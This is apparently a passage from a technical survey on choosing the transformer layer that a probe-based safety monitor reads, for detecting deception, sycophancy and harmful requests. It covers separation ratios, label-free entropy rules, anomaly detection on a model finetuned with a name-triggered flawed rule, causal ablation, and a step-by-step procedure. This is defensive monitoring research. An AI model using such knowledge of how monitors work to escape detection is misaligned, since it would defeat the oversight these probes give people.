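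Jiang takes the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule gives a stable choice when the profile is flat, and it still selects the most accurate layer when that layer is clearly better than the rest. On the nearly flat AUROC profile from Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, it would choose layer 11 or earlier instead of layer 12.

However, preferring the shallowest layer can be a mistake for a monitor. Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal on negated statements that Marks and Tegmark did. At layers 4 to 10, their probes trained on simple facts had an AUROC close to 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts also classified the negated statements correctly.

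To see why, they compared two directions. True and false statements swap sides along the first direction when the sentence contains "not", but stay on the same sides along the second. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the second accounted for more. A sweep on statements without "not" doesn't reveal this change, so a builder should break ties between layers by testing them on examples of a different kind from the training data, and use depth only if they are still tied.

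### Class-separation ratios

Instead of training a probe at every layer, a builder can calculate how well the two classes separate. Poulis and colleagues describe two earlier studies that chose their layer by the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them. One of these, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), analysed layer 12, which happens to be where the two directions were equally strong. A related score at layer l is

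S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The numerator is the distance between the average activations of the two classes, and tr Σ is the total variance of a class over all directions. The calculation is fast and involves no training choices, but it needs the same labels as a sweep.

The score S falls when activations vary more in directions that a probe can ignore, as does the ratio measured on Anthropic's sleeper agent. Suppose the class averages are 2 apart along one direction, where each class has a variance of 1, and there are 100 other directions unrelated to the label. If each of those has a variance of 1, S is 2/√101, or 0.20. If each has a variance of 4, S is 2/√401, or 0.10. If activations are normally distributed, a linear probe that reads only the useful direction has an AUROC of 0.92 in both cases.

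Poulis and colleagues calculated the variance ratio for all their tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so it cannot identify one layer that suits them all. Calculating the ratio still takes little compute and can narrow the candidate layers before a sweep.

### Waiting until the direction settles

Separation may peak while the model is still changing how it represents a concept. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) proposed reading the layer after this change has finished. He studied 17 concepts, including deception and data theft, in 29 language models, with about 250 pairs of texts for each concept. At every layer, he took the difference of means between texts that express the concept and texts that don't.

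Henry split each model's depth into zones, each containing one peak of the score S(l), with boundaries at the low points between peaks. He calls the layer just after a zone the handoff layer. The direction rotated a great deal within a zone, and the cosine between the directions at its start and end averaged 0.285. A probe from the start of a zone, applied to activations at its end, would register only about 28% of the distance between the class averages. Two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling error explains little of the rotation.

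To compare layers, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations and measured how much of the separation remained at the model's last layer. Removing it at the handoff layers worked better than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69%). But handoff layers always lie at or beyond the peak, and removing a concept later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. When Henry compared handoff layers with other layers at a similar depth, removal at the handoff layers worked better in only 263 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance.

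The advantage therefore came from depth, as Henry concludes, not from choosing a layer after the direction settles. The test also measured how well one can suppress a concept, not how well a probe recognises it in new texts. The rotation does explain why a builder who moves a probe to another layer has to retrain it.

### Measures that need no labels

Skean and colleagues tested three label-free rules on their 32 embedding tasks. The first picks the layer with the lowest entropy across a set of texts, using one average vector per text. The other two, InfoNCE and DiME, measure invariance, meaning how little typing errors change the activations. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when two misspelled copies of the same text are easy to match among many others. DiME uses matrix-based entropy to compare matched copies with random pairings.

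| Layer | Average score in Pythia 410M | Average score in LLM2Vec 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, found with labels | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Last layer | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| Lowest entropy across texts | 48.1 | 50.4 |

In Pythia, all three rules did better than using the last layer, and the best recovered nearly half of the possible gain. In LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings, choosing the layer with the lowest entropy scored 13.5 points lower than using the last layer. Only the InfoNCE rule beat the last layer in both models, by less than one point each time.

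Skean and colleagues also report strong relationships between their measures and the task scores across the layers of a model. But the strongest measure in Pythia was DiME, while the strongest in BERT were entropy across texts and another measure of invariance. They mainly used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so a builder can't tell from a high value whether to look for the lowest or the highest entropy. They also prove that a layer with a low InfoNCE loss must have a high entropy across texts, which suggests looking for the highest.

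Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, did look for high entropy. They were choosing layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them. The small model receives activations from a few of the large model's layers, and decoding is faster when the large model accepts more of the drafted tokens. In Qwen3-4B, using the three layers with the highest joint entropy led to 1.6 to 2.2% more accepted tokens than the usual choice of an early, a middle and a late layer. The three layers with the lowest joint entropy did worst.

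That lowest-entropy set consisted of the first two layers and the last, and these might have done badly for other reasons. When choosing a single layer, Goel and colleagues also had to require that it lie in the second half of the model, because the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B has high entropy. Their task is very different from monitoring, but the result shows that low entropy isn't a general sign of a useful layer.

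Even a good label-free rule tends to choose layers less well than a small labelled set does. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) looked for the layer to amplify to make a model rely more on the text in its prompt. The choice was stable across 20 repeated trials with 500 labelled validation examples. A rule without labels found the same layer in two Llama models but generally did worse.

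Anomaly detection is another way to avoid needing labels for bad behaviour. The research group EleutherAI finetuned Mistral 7B to answer correctly when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to follow a flawed rule when another set did. Its detector was fitted only to examples of the correct behaviour. It measured how far new activations lay from the activations on those examples, allowing for their usual spread. Combining the scores of all layers gave an average AUROC of 0.87. However, some datasets needed settings that were hard to tune, and tuning them would require the labelled anomalies the method is meant to avoid. Features based on how interventions affect a probe were much less sensitive to the choice of layer, but their average score was slightly lower.

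### Compression as a selector

The claim that middle layers compress their input leads to two possible rules, one looser than the other. The looser rule is to read any layer in the compressed phase, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place between about 20% and 85% of the depth. Nearly every best layer in the studies of safety probes falls in this range. The exceptions include layer 28 of 32, which was best for sentences OPT had written itself, and the deepest layers that passed Wu and Shi's checks.

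This agreement is weak evidence for the rule because the range is so wide. In an 80-layer model, it leaves 52 candidates. Identifying one layer out of 80 takes 6.3 bits of information, and the rule provides only 0.6 of them. Avoiding the first fifth and the last seventh of the model would give the same result without any theory of compression.

The strict version of the rule is to read the layer with the lowest entropy. Qwen2.5-7B allows a rough test, because both its entropy and its probes have been measured. Its entropy within prompts was lowest at a relative depth of 0.11, which is about layer 3 of 28. Wu and Wei's probes for false statements worked best at layer 19, and their error kept falling from the first layer to that one. The two measurements used different texts, but that alone can't explain a gap of 16 layers.

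No published study seems to correlate a measure of compression with the performance of a safety probe layer by layer. The comparison by Skean and colleagues comes closest, but it used general embedding tasks, and only one of them concerned toxicity.

Such a study would be easy to run, but a simple correlation across layers would not settle the matter. Suppose that entropy follows a parabola with its lowest point at a relative depth of 0.5, and probe scores follow an upside-down parabola with its peak at 0.6. Their correlation is −0.79, whatever caused the two curves. A better test would measure what a builder loses by following the rule:

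1. Take at least ten models from several families, and several behaviours, such as deception, sabotage and harmful requests.
2. At each layer, measure the entropy within prompts (with and without the first token), the entropy across prompts, and the intrinsic dimension.
3. Train a probe at each layer and score it on a kind of data that was not in its training set.
4. For every combination of model and behaviour, subtract the score at the layer with the lowest entropy from the score at the best layer.
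5. Compare this loss with the loss from always reading a fixed depth, such as 0.65, and from reading a random layer between 20% and 85%.

If compression is useful for deciding which layer to read, choosing the layer by compression should give a clearly smaller average loss than using a fixed depth. Repeating the sweep without the massive activation would help show whether compression also causes the good scores.

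### Reading a property and using it

A causal test is meant to find the layer the model relies on. Usually, the builder trains a probe at each layer, removes the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs, and chooses the layer where performance drops the most. The appeal is that a probe there reads something that influences the model's behaviour rather than a by-product.

Jiang found that this layer and the one where a probe reads best are different. He finetuned three small pretrained models on the bracket task and swept all their layers:

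| Model | Highest layer number | Layer with the best probe | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 11 | 11 | 7 | 30 |
| Mamba 130M | 23 | 23 | 19 | 46 |
| Pythia 410M | 23 | 22 | 9 | 21 |

Layer numbers start at 0. In Mamba, removing the direction at the layer with the best probe caused a drop of less than one point. The largest drop varied by about 20 points between training runs in each model, but the order of the two layers was the same in all three. Bajwa and Poesio found the same order when they added their directions for sycophancy and high-stakes situations.

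Removing one direction is also a poor test of whether a model needs the information. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model reads the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change even though it uses the property. When Jiang retrained probes after removing a direction, the probes recovered their original accuracy in nearly every case.

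He then removed up to 256 directions one after another, as Boxo and colleagues had done. The models' task was to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where removing a single direction had shown almost no effect. Removing the full set reduced Pythia 160M's accuracy above chance by 71% and Mamba's by 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Most of these removals reached the limit before the probe fell to chance, so doing this at every layer of a large model would take a great deal of computation.

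A monitor only has to read the property, so there is no special reason to choose the layer with the largest causal effect. A causal test is more useful for deciding where to change a model's behaviour, or for finding which tokens carry the information, as Marks and Tegmark did.

### A procedure

For a builder with some labelled examples, these results support the following steps:

1. Fix the tokens the probe will read, the way it combines their scores, and the false positive rate the monitor can afford. Each of these can change which layer is best.
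2. Divide the labelled examples into three sets, for training, selection and the final test. Keep paired or otherwise related texts in the same set.
3. Put at least one kind of example in the selection set that is missing from the training set. For a deception probe, this could be honest answers from a model that has a reason to lie. For harmful requests, it could be ones that the model accepts.
4. Train the same simple probe at every layer, including the first and last few. In a very deep model, start with every fourth layer and then fill in the gaps around the best ones.
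5. Score each layer on the selection set by AUROC and by the detection rate at the chosen false positive rate, separately for each kind of example.
6. List all layers whose scores are within one standard error of the best. Among these, keep the ones that do best on their weakest kind of example.
7. If several neighbouring layers remain, take one in the middle of the run. The results on negated statements are a reason to avoid the shallowest.
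8. Write down the layer and the threshold, as Wu and Shi did with their layers when they registered their analysis. Then run the final test once and report that score.

With 10,000 labels or more, it is worth training a probe on all layers as well and comparing the two in the final test.

The builder should repeat the sweep whenever the model is replaced or finetuned, the probe reads different tokens, or the prompt template changes. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the old ones, and the old probes did much worse at some layers. If the monitor misses a new kind of harmful behaviour, the builder should add examples of it to the training and selection sets and start again from step 2, because the old scores don't measure how well any layer detects it.
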